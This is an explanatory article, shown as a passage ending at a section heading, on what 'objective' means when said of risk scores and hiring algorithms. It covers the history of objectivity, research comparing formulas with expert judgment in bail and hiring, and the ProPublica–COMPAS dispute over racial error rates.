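# Claims of machine objectivity in policy fights over automated decisions

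## What "objective" means when it is said of a machine

Courts use software to help decide whom to jail before trial, employers use it to help decide whom to interview, and armies have begun to use it to pick targets. The people who sell these systems, defend them or write laws about them often call them objective, neutral or more rational than human judgement. Opponents answer that the software repeats the prejudices of the people and records it came from. This dispute has been part of American criminal justice and employment law for over a decade, and of US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2025. It is hard to follow partly because people on all sides use "objective" for several different properties.

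Anne Milgram, attorney general of New Jersey from 2007 to 2010, gave a typical example in a 2014 TED talk. According to *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, by the historian of science Peter Galison, she said that judges have the best intentions when they decide who is dangerous, but decide subjectively, like the baseball scouts who once went on instinct. She said judges needed an "objective measure of risk", which they would then temper with their own judgement. By then she had led a team at the Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, that built such a measure. It was a risk score, a number or category that a fixed rule computes from recorded facts to estimate how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss court.

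Milgram objected to subjective decisions because they are often wrong, so she was promising accuracy. Her remark about the scouts suggests that she also thought personal judgement was a defect in itself and that a procedure should replace it. A score could achieve either aim without the other.

### How people make a score

A county that wants a score for people awaiting trial starts by gathering the files of past defendants, and somebody decides which years and agencies to include. The files hold what police and clerks wrote down, so unreported offences are missing. The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes the same problem in road repair. Street Bump, a smartphone app, logged the bumps drivers hit so that a city could send repair crews, but more reports came from wealthier neighbourhoods because smartphones were more common there.

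Next, people choose which facts the machine will use. Milgram's team began with more than nine hundred candidate factors and kept the nine most predictive. The team used statistics to narrow the list, but people drew it up and decide what to leave off it. A home address, for example, may help predict rearrest and also serve as a proxy, or stand-in, for race.

Somebody also has to choose the label, the recorded outcome that the score predicts. Milgram's team asked whether a person would commit a new crime, commit a violent act, or come back to court. Court files record whether people come back. No file lists the crimes people actually commit, so developers commonly substitute rearrest, which depends on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on what people do.

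The weights settle how much each fact matters. Take an invented county whose statistician uses three facts, each entered as 1 or 0: an earlier conviction (a), a pending charge (b) and being under 23 (c). A common method, logistic regression, estimates the probability of rearrest as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2 + 1.1a + 0.6b + 0.5c.

The computer adjusts the four numbers to make the estimates fit past cases as closely as possible. The statistician has already chosen the form of the equation and the measure of misfit, known as the loss function. For a defendant of 30 with an earlier conviction and a pending charge, z = −0.3, which gives a probability of about 43%.

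Whether to jail a defendant with a 43% chance of rearrest depends on a separate choice, the cut-off. Suppose the county jails everyone it flags as high risk. Let p be the probability of rearrest, F the harm of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and M the harm of releasing someone whom police then rearrest. Flagging makes sense when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is greater than F / (F + M). An official who thinks a mistaken release is four times as bad as a needless jailing should flag everyone above 20%, including this defendant. One who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should set the cut-off at 50% and release him. The ratio of F to M can't be derived from the court files.

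Systems differ in how easily an outsider can find these choices. In a points table, the developer rounds the weights to whole numbers, so the county above might give 2 points for a conviction and 1 for each of the other two facts. A clerk can add the points by hand, and a defence lawyer can check the sum. A larger trained statistical model may combine thousands of weights in ways that nobody can summarise briefly, although it still gives the same answer to the same input until someone retrains it.

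A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can score job applicants without any label for good employees or list of facts. Its developer trains it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then adjusts it, partly by rewarding the answers that raters prefer. An employer can ask it to mark a CV out of ten. The choices that shape the mark are in the training text, the raters' instructions and the wording of the employer's request. Because these programs usually pick each word partly at random, the same CV can get a 6 one time and an 8 the next.

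### Seven things the word can mean

People who call a system of this kind objective may mean any of the following:

- It is consistent. The same facts produce the same score on Monday and on Friday, before a lenient judge or a harsh one.
- It is accurate, or at any rate more accurate than the people who would otherwise decide.
- It treats groups equally, so that its mistakes do not fall harder on one race or sex. This was the point at issue over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts across the United States have used.
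- It is blind to group membership, because nobody feeds it race or sex. Workday, an American company that sells hiring tools (software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants), has defended its products in this way.
- An audit has cleared it. An audit is a test of a system's behaviour against a stated standard, and its worth depends a good deal on who ran it and who paid.
- It has no emotions. Defenders of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them, argue that a machine cannot kill out of fear or revenge.
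- Its raw output is the truth, so that anyone who corrects it for bias makes it less truthful. US federal AI policy has leaned on this idea since 2025.

A rule can have several of these properties and lack another. Stinson gives the example of alphabetical order. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes by surname and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Classes at the end of the alphabet got teachers last, so children whose surnames began with Z started school two weeks late. The rule was perfectly consistent, involved no emotion and took no account of race, but most of these children were Chinese-Canadian.

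Stinson uses the case to argue against a view she attributes to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, that machine-learning systems are biased only when their data are. The school boards' data were correct, and the only way to "fix" them would have been to give children new surnames. She adds that the same ordering does no harm at a conference registration desk, where everyone gets a badge. In her view, it makes little sense to ask whether a rule is biased without knowing what task it is used for.

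### Counting the mistakes

Arguments about accuracy and equality between groups depend on a few standard numerical measures. In an invented example, a tool scores 100 people in each of two groups, and two years later the records show whom police rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged high risk, rearrested | 35 | 14 |
| Flagged high risk, not rearrested | 15 | 6 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 15 | 6 |
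| Not flagged, not rearrested | 35 | 74 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs: 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged as high-risk among those for whom the outcome did not occur. It is 15 of 50, or 30%, in group A and 6 of 80, or 7.5%, in group B.

The false negative rate is the share of people for whom the outcome occurred that the tool failed to flag. It is 15 of 50 in group A and 6 of 20 in group B, or 30% in both.

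Predictive parity holds when the same share of flagged people in every group have the outcome. It holds here because police rearrested 35 of the 50 flagged people in group A and 14 of the 20 in group B, which is 70% in each. A seller could therefore truthfully tell the county that a flag means the same thing in both groups, and a defence lawyer could truthfully reply that, among people who were not rearrested, those in group A were four times as likely as those in group B to have been flagged.

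AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking and does not depend on any one cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the flag is the only score, group A has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one person who was rearrested and one who was not. In 1,225 pairs only the rearrested person has the flag, and in 1,050 the two are tied, so the AUC is (1,225 + 525) / 2,500 = 0.70. All of these measures treat the label as correct, so if police wrongly arrest someone who was flagged, the table counts the flag as a correct prediction.

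### Where the word got its force

The modern sense of "objectivity" is younger than modern science. It entered the dictionaries of the main European languages only around 1850, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, about when scientists took up photography and self-registering instruments. Galison and his fellow historian Lorraine Daston traced the change through scientific atlases, the books of standard images from which specialists learned what a skull or a crystal looks like. An eighteenth-century anatomist drew a skeleton carefully and then corrected its imperfections to show the ideal type. From about the 1830s, scientists began to take pride in leaving such imperfections in their images.

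Daston and Galison called this ideal mechanical objectivity, the removal of personal judgement by following a fixed procedure. In a 1992 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* quotes, they describe "a relentless search to replace individual volition and discretion" with mechanical routine. A picture could be objective in this new sense and still contain an error its maker knew about. Galison mentions microscopists who reproduced the yellow tinge at the edge of an image even though they knew it came from the lens, not from the specimen.

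Daston, in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, separates this ideal from two others also called objectivity. Ontological objectivity concerns the fit between a theory and the world. Aperspectival objectivity means removing the quirks of particular observers. Milgram's appeal conflates all three, since she wanted a measure that was right about defendants, followed a procedure, and did not vary with the judge.

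Galison argues that from the 1930s onward, scientists ran into the limits of following rules. Trained observers classified the spectra of stars better than any fixed procedure could, and doctors read brain-wave recordings better than early automatic analysis did. Atlas makers began to write openly that trained judgement was part of their work. Galison takes this history as a warning for courts. It shows that following a procedure and being right are different things, and that scientists have had to give up some of one to get more of the other. It is weaker evidence on whether judges or formulas predict better, because computers have since become good at much of this kind of classification.

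The historian Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, gives a political explanation for why public officials want the procedure so badly. Officials and professions that face suspicion and strong rivals adopt rules and numbers, because a number seems to come from nobody in particular. Those the public trusts can simply use their own judgement.

His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, challenged the figures at congressional hearings. Then the Corps and another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California, and their different methods of counting benefits gave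 contradictory answers. The fight lasted more than a decade and persuaded officials that they needed uniform methods and academic economists to apply them. Porter calls the resulting authority "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". In an interview in Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, he adds that there is power in being able to depart from the rules, and that accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to do so.

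Judges have traditionally had that credibility, and on Porter's account the call for risk scores is a sign that they are losing it. The law professor Jessica Eaglin, in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment*, shows that the loss began well before Milgram. American states put estimates of risk into parole guidelines in the 1970s and sentencing guidelines in the 1980s. Advocates of the newer tools cite this history to argue that software only does better what people were already trying to do. Eaglin objects that once everyone accepts that story, the debate narrows to technical accuracy and leaves out race and the purpose of punishment. Her claim is about how people talk and think, which is harder to test than a false positive rate. Porter's theory is also limited, since it explains why distrusted officials turn to numbers but not whether those numbers are good.

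Numbers can also involve value judgements. The Nixon administration tied social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would come automatically, without party bargaining. The philosopher Julian Reiss, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, has pointed out that such an index depends on the assumption that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her. That ethical view is contestable, yet most people treat the index as a plain measurement.

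### Whether a program can be free of values

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson sets aside the familiar point that data reflect past injustice. She argues that even a superhuman engineer with no commercial pressures could not write a value-free program for making decisions about people.

The argument begins with induction, the step from past cases to new ones. Any finite set of cases fits indefinitely many general rules. If people with pending charges were rearrested more often in the county's files, the pattern might hold for everyone, or only for the young, or only in those years. The files alone cannot settle which, so the designer has to bring assumptions, such as a preference for simple rules. Defenders of value-free science accept this but reply that the assumptions can be purely intellectual. They usually cite the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's list of accuracy,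 consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness.

Johnson, following the philosopher Helen Longino, answers that items on Kuhn's list are less neutral than they look. She uses the example of the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 at one recommended dose for both sexes. Treating the male body as the standard case was the simpler theory. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice what they should take, and that many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Preferring the simpler theory meant accepting a social assumption about whose body counts as normal. The example is open to objection, though, because the single dose was also inaccurate, and a researcher who cared only about accuracy had reason enough to object to it.

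Her other argument, from inductive risk, is harder to rebut. Richard Rudner made it in 1953, arguing that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so how sure one must be before accepting it depends on how serious a mistake would be. Johnson imagines software that detects human shapes. If it switches on office lights, 75% accuracy is a nuisance. If it stops a car from hitting pedestrians, nobody should accept less than near perfection. The invented county faced the same choice when it had to decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake before it could set its threshold at 20% or 50%.

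The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a good reply to Rudner's argument in 1956: scientists should state probabilities and leave others to accept or reject hypotheses. On this view, a risk score only gives a probability, such as 43%, and the judge makes the value judgments. The developer's guide to COMPAS fits this view, since it treats assessment as the first of five steps and leaves interpretation and planning to practitioners. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who states 43% has already accepted the hypothesis that 43% is the right figure, which can also be a serious mistake. Johnson adds that judges do respond to the scores, whatever the designers intended. She grants that a program that only updated probabilities on fixed evidence might escape Rudner's argument. Few programs do only this, because most people buy them to sort cases.

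If Johnson is right, a seller cannot claim that no human values went into a score. He can still make the more modest but still strong claim that anyone can read a written rule, argue with it, and run it again on the same facts, which nobody can do with a judge's impression of a defendant. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about measurement. The height of the Eiffel Tower depends on a conventional unit, but not on who measures it. Porter, though sceptical, gives an example from tax law. If the law merely asked citizens for a fair contribution, they would dwell on their hardships and exploit every loophole. Experts with the power to set each person's bill might do better than the rules, but practice would vary from place to place and taxpayers would soon suspect abuse.

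This defence depends on people being able to see the rule. Galison cites the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler on how trade secrets damage a defendant's chance of a fair hearing. He compares this with what happened just after the Second World War, when Kodak and Ilford perfected a film that recorded the tracks of subatomic particles but refused to tell physicists what was in it. The physicists could never be fully confident that they understood their own instrument. Similarly, a defendant has no way to check whether a secret score is as consistent as a published one.

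### How many people believe it

*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring or parole without human supervision. 34% would let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole. The survey did not include a question about whether AI is objective, and someone could think it unbiased and still want a person to answer for the decision.

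Respondents in other polls rate AI's knowledge much more highly than its fairness. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), also from July, found that 44% of respondents thought AI better than people at factual questions and 18% thought it worse. On complex reasoning, the figures were 33% and 28%. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens, conducted from 31 March to 2 April, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 32% trusted it to make unbiased decisions, while 56% did not. When asked to compare AI with professionals, 10% thought it better at judging court cases and 57% thought it worse. For choosing job candidates, the figures were 12% and 50%.

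Opinion was closer when the question was about neutrality. In June 2025, Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025) found that 39% of 1,000 adults said generative AI is not a neutral tool, 35% said it is, and 26% were unsure. The oldest figures, from a 2018 Pew Research Center survey that Johnson cites, are the most favourable to machines. In that survey, 40% thought computer programs could make decisions free of human bias, and 58% thought they would always reflect it. The questions are worded too differently to show a trend.

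Evidence also suggests that people who want fairness from software disagree about what it is. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants of every political leaning approved of an algorithm described as equally likely to recommend people whatever their demographic group. They disagreed about one that favoured historically marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated it as highly as the equal-treatment version, while conservatives rated it as badly as one that favoured the historically privileged. In the bail experiment, the disagreement was between racial minorities and the majority. Telling participants beforehand that the system was unjust did not change their opinions of the algorithms.

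## Whether a formula predicts better than a person

Psychologists were comparing the accuracy of formulas and experts decades before courts bought software. An official who prefers a risk score to a judge's opinion because the score is more accurate needs four things to be true:

- Formulas predict at least as well as experts.
- The label is the outcome the official cares about, or close to it.
- Researchers compared the formula and the judge on the same people.
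- The gain in accuracy is large enough to matter.

The evidence that formulas match experts is strong and has held up for seventy years. The other three premises are true only in some settings.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book published in 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a fixed formula would predict better than a clinician given the same kind of facts. Clinicians of the time would interview a patient or prisoner, read the file and form an overall view of what he was likely to do. Meehl found about twenty studies that had compared the two methods on outcomes such as college grades, parole violations and recovery from mental illness. In every study the formula did as well as the clinicians or better, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical,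 Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They call the formula's way of combining facts "formal, algorithmic, objective", which is close to what Daston and Galison meant by mechanical objectivity.

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with experts in predicting health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which is still a reason to use the formula where it is cheaper to run.

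In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues reviewed studies comparing formulas with expert judgment in hiring and university admissions. As far as possible, they kept to studies where the experts had at least as much information as the formula, which left 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured success by correlation, which is 0 for a worthless forecast and 1 for a perfect one.

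| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula predicts job performance much better than the experts do, but neither correlation is high. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in job performance that a forecast accounts for, about 19% for the formula and 8% for the experts.

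Many of the studies are old and small. The earliest dates from 1943, and in one from 1964, with 38 students, university staff beat the formula by 0.74 to 0.54. A formula also predicts better on the sample used to set its weights than on a new one. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their harshest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not do better than the formula on either.

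People seem to be good at collecting information and poor at combining it. An interviewer may treat past achievements as decisive for one candidate and barely consider them for the next. Psychologists describe the loss with a model that has three main quantities. R is the correlation that the best formula achieves. G measures how closely the expert's usual weights agree with the best ones, and S how consistently the expert sticks to those usual weights. If experts have no useful insight beyond the formula, their correlation with the outcome is

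r = R × G × S.

For job performance, 0.28 = 0.44 × G × S, so G × S is about 0.64. An expert with fairly good weights (G = 0.8) who applied them fairly consistently (S = 0.8) would predict this poorly.

The model also explains an odd result from 1970 that Kuncel and colleagues cite. Researchers worked out the weights an expert used on average, turned them into a formula, and found that it predicted better than the expert. The formula had the expert's mistaken weights but applied them the same way every time, which amounts to setting S at 1. Consistency therefore contributes to accuracy, although a perfectly consistent rule with bad weights will still predict badly.

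Defenders of expert judgement reply that experts can adapt when a job changes, while a formula keeps using old weights. Kuncel and colleagues answer that nobody has documented a case of this in hiring, and that predictions stay fairly good unless a weight flips from positive to negative. Their answer is convincing for stable jobs, but less so for a bail court in a county that has just changed which offences lead to arrest.

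### When the label is not the thing that matters

All of these studies measure the formula's accuracy against a recorded outcome. If the record is systematically wrong, a formula can learn the error, and a test against the same record will count that as a success.

In a hypothetical example, 40% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. Police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so the rearrest rates are 20% and 10%. A formula that predicts rearrest accurately will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous on average. A judge who correctly saw no difference in reoffending would do worse when predictions are checked against rearrests.

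*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database of convicted offenders* describes one attempt to avoid this. The authors trained their models on convictions because a court has to find someone guilty before the record counts him as a reoffender. This excludes people whom police arrested wrongly but, as the authors say, it also excludes every crime that nobody detected or that never reached a verdict. Convictions also depend on prosecutors and plea bargains, so using them replaces some of the influence of the police with that of other officials.

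Missing a court date is a better label because the court records who turned up. But it puts a defendant who mixed up the day in the same category as one who fled the state.

In hiring, the label is often a supervisor's rating, which is among the measures of job performance that Kuncel and colleagues used. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. In 1996 Deniz Ones, one of Kuncel's co-authors, and two other researchers estimated the correlation between two supervisors' ratings at about 0.52. If this disagreement is just random noise, it makes both methods look less accurate than they are. The usual correction divides each correlation by the square root of the label's reliability, here √0.52, or about 0.72. This would raise the formula's correlation from 0.44 to about 0.61 and the experts' from 0.28 to about 0.39, widening the gap between them.

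Bias in the ratings is more serious than noise. If managers give higher ratings to people who share their background, a formula fitted to those ratings will favour the same people, and it will look accurate when tested against later ratings from the same managers. No statistical correction can remove this bias without other evidence of who works well. A similar problem arose in American health care, where a program used spending on patients as a measure of how ill they were.

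### The defendants whose conduct nobody sees

When a judge jails a defendant, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are recorded only for the people someone selected, in this case for release.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and police rearrest 12 of those released. A formula set to release the same number would choose 70 of the same people, plus 10 whom the judge jailed. Police rearrested 7 of the 70, but no one knows how many of the other 10 would have been rearrested if released. The formula's total could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 17, which might be much better or much worse than the judge's 12.

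The judge may have jailed the 10 for a reason that is not in the data, such as a threat to a witness. Assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records would then understate the danger of releasing them and make the formula look better than it is.

Economists get round the problem by using the court's rota. In many cities the judge a defendant sees depends on the shift in which he arrives, so over thousands of cases strict and lenient judges see much the same mix of people. A researcher can take the people a lenient judge released and use the formula to choose the riskiest of them for jail, until the release rate matches a strict judge's. The outcomes for everyone still free are on record, because the lenient judge released them all. If a smaller share of them got into trouble than of the people the strict judge released, the formula's choices were better.

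In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a machine-learning model with judges, using New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained the model on defendants' records and simulated what would happen if the city followed its risk ranking. Crime fell by up to 24.7% in a simulation that kept the number of people jailed the same. In another, the city jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Some of the gain came from the 1% of defendants ranked riskiest. Judges released nearly half of them, and more than half of those released failed to return to court.

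In these headline figures, "crime" means failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider. The researchers also found reductions in other kinds of misconduct, including violent crime. The figures are the high end of a simulation's results. They depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and on the assumption that every judge would follow the ranking.

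### What happens when people overrule the formula

Judges who receive a score are usually free to ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city used that freedom in 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges went against 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

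A judge may overrule the score because she thinks the county jails too many people. That is a disagreement about values, like the choice of cut-off in the earlier example. To avoid counting it as a mistake, the authors compared each judge with the formula at her own release rate. If she released 85% of defendants, they asked how many of the 85% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been in trouble with the police.

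The judges had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so the authors again relied on the rota. If, for example, 10% of released low-scoring defendants got into trouble under judges who released 80% of them, and 11% did under judges who released 90%, then extending the line gives 12% for a judge who released them all. That is the estimate of the formula's result. It depends on the line being roughly straight, though the authors got similar answers with other ways of extending it. Without the rota, the same records are consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the formula.

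One study of bail decisions found that 90% of the judges it examined did worse than the formula when they overruled it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked the cases to overrule at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges beat the formula. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants whose records looked similar, so their advantage probably came from facts that the formula did not use. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money when deciding on bail, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, and they were more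 likely to have worked in law enforcement. Otherwise the two groups had similar backgrounds. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to use in deciding which judges to trust to override the formula.

The conditions in this city suited the formula. Judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes, and they rarely questioned the defendant. Judges who hear a full argument from both sides might learn more useful information. Angelova and colleagues published the final version in 2025, but the decisions it covers are at least six years old.

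In a 2024 paper, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting who will miss court or get into trouble, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This more cautious figure is a minimum, so it does not contradict the 90%, which came from a different city and a different method. It leaves open the possibility that many judges predict quite well.

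*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used records from 15 firms that had bought an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test sorted each applicant into a green, yellow or red group, and recruiters could hire whomever they liked. The firms introduced it at different places at different times, which made it possible to compare workers hired with and without it. Testing raised the average time new workers stayed by about 15%, according to the NBER summary of the study, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

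The authors then counted exceptions, cases in which a recruiter hired a yellow applicant over an available green one, or a red one over an available yellow or green one. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if they had spotted something the test missed. This evidence is weaker than that of the bail studies because the exceptions were not assigned at random. The records also do not show job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants all turned the job down appears to have overruled the test.

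The choice of outcome to predict matters here too. The firms had good reason to care how long people stayed, since half of the workers who left did so within 99 days and all of them had received paid training. But at the firms that recorded output per hour, workers the test rated green produced no more than those it rated red. The test was useful for finding people who would stay, but of little use for finding people who would be good at the work. The company that sold the test also supplied the data.

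*Voice AI in Firms*, a 2025 paper by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, reports an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. Many were randomly assigned to speak to either a human recruiter or a voice program built on a language model. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants who spoke to the program got 12% more job offers, and were 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be there a month later. The machine gathered the information and people combined it, whereas the older studies recommend that people gather it and a formula combine it. So the experiment does not show that a language model would make better hiring decisions by itself.

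### How much accuracy is enough

The best-known challenge to risk scores came from a 2018 study by the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the person's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier offences as an adult and as a juvenile. The participants predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, and the commercial score COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Dressel and Farid also matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

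The result is relevant in American courts, which can refuse to hear expert testimony that tells jurors only what they could work out for themselves. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have cited the study to argue that the tools are no more accurate than a lay person.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments with 645 participants. When the researchers repeated Dressel and Farid's set-up, they got much the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. In that set-up, participants were told after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely learn. About half of the defendants had been rearrested, so guessing "yes" half the time was sensible. The researchers then varied both conditions. When the question was about rearrest for a violent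 crime, which happened to 11% of defendants, COMPAS was right 89% of the time and people who got feedback 83%. People without feedback were right 60% of the time and kept overestimating the danger, although the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were.

Anyone who answered "no" every time would also have scored 89%, so Lin and colleagues also looked at how well people and models ranked risk. In one set of records, from a south-western state, 9% of people went back to prison. When participants had a fuller description of each person, the half they ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who went back. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by an existing risk score and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own model. A half picked at random would have contained 50%.

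The reply shows that formulas beat untrained people in conditions more like those of a real court. Neither study included judges, so the reply does not show that formulas beat them. That comparison comes from the bail studies, in which the formula did better than most judges.

More computing power has not improved predictions much. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review of models that predict reoffending, found an AUC of 0.74, about halfway between guessing and a perfect ranking, and little difference between simple and complex models. Angelova and colleagues found that the simple points table used in the city they studied predicted nearly as well as a much more complex model of the kind that Kleinberg and colleagues used. This suggests that predictions are limited mostly by the records, which hold a few facts about each person's past and none about what will happen to them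 later.

Whether the model is accurate enough depends on how the county uses its scores. Suppose the south-western records cover 1,000 people, 90 of whom will return to prison. The researchers' model puts 72 of those 90 among the 500 people it ranks as riskiest, while the participants put 52 there. If the county has enough probation officers to help 500 people, using the model lets it help 20 more of those who need it. If the county uses the same list to decide whom to keep locked up, it will hold 428 people who would not have returned to prison.

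## Whether a risk score treats races equally

In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit American news organisation, reported that the COMPAS risk score was right about most defendants but that its mistakes more often disadvantaged black defendants. The company that sold COMPAS and a group of criminologists answered that the score was unbiased. Both sides used the same records, and most of their arithmetic was sound, but they disagreed about what it means to treat two groups equally. Within a year, researchers had proved that a score can rarely meet both sides' definitions.

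### What COMPAS asks and reports

Tim Brennan, then a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. Their product, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Some ask whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs and how often he got into fights at school. Another asks whether he agrees that a hungry person has a right to steal. None asks about race. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula for predicting future crime included education and employment, but it kept the calculation secret.

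In Broward County, Florida, a defendant awaiting trial got at least three COMPAS scores, for the risk of a new crime, of a violent crime and of missing court. Each score runs from 1 to 10. The developers split a comparison population into ten equal groups by risk, so a 7 puts the defendant in the seventh group from the bottom and does not mean a 70% chance of rearrest. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Judges elsewhere have seen them at sentencing, a practice Eric Loomis challenged in Wisconsin's supreme court.

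### What ProPublica measured

ProPublica used Florida's strong open-records laws to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters matched scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a jail booking for a new offence within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They treated a medium or high score as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones.

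The main comparison covers 7,214 people, including these 6,150:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people rearrested | 63% | 59% |

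Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be flagged. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than black ones to have a low score. *Machine Bias* illustrated this with pairs of cases. A black 18-year-old woman who had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle got an 8, and a white 41-year-old man who had shoplifted and had convictions for armed robbery got a 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. The evidence of a racial pattern is in the table, since a pair of cases shows only that the score makes mistakes.

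Differences in criminal history explain part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova looked only at people whom police did not rearrest. The odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge.

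ProPublica's data also overstated reoffending, because ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two full years but kept them if police had already rearrested them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year rearrest rate at 36.2%, not 45.1%. Correcting the data hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap remains, but it makes a flag less reliable. Assuming unchanged error rates, police rearrested about 52% of flagged people, not 61%.

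### The replies

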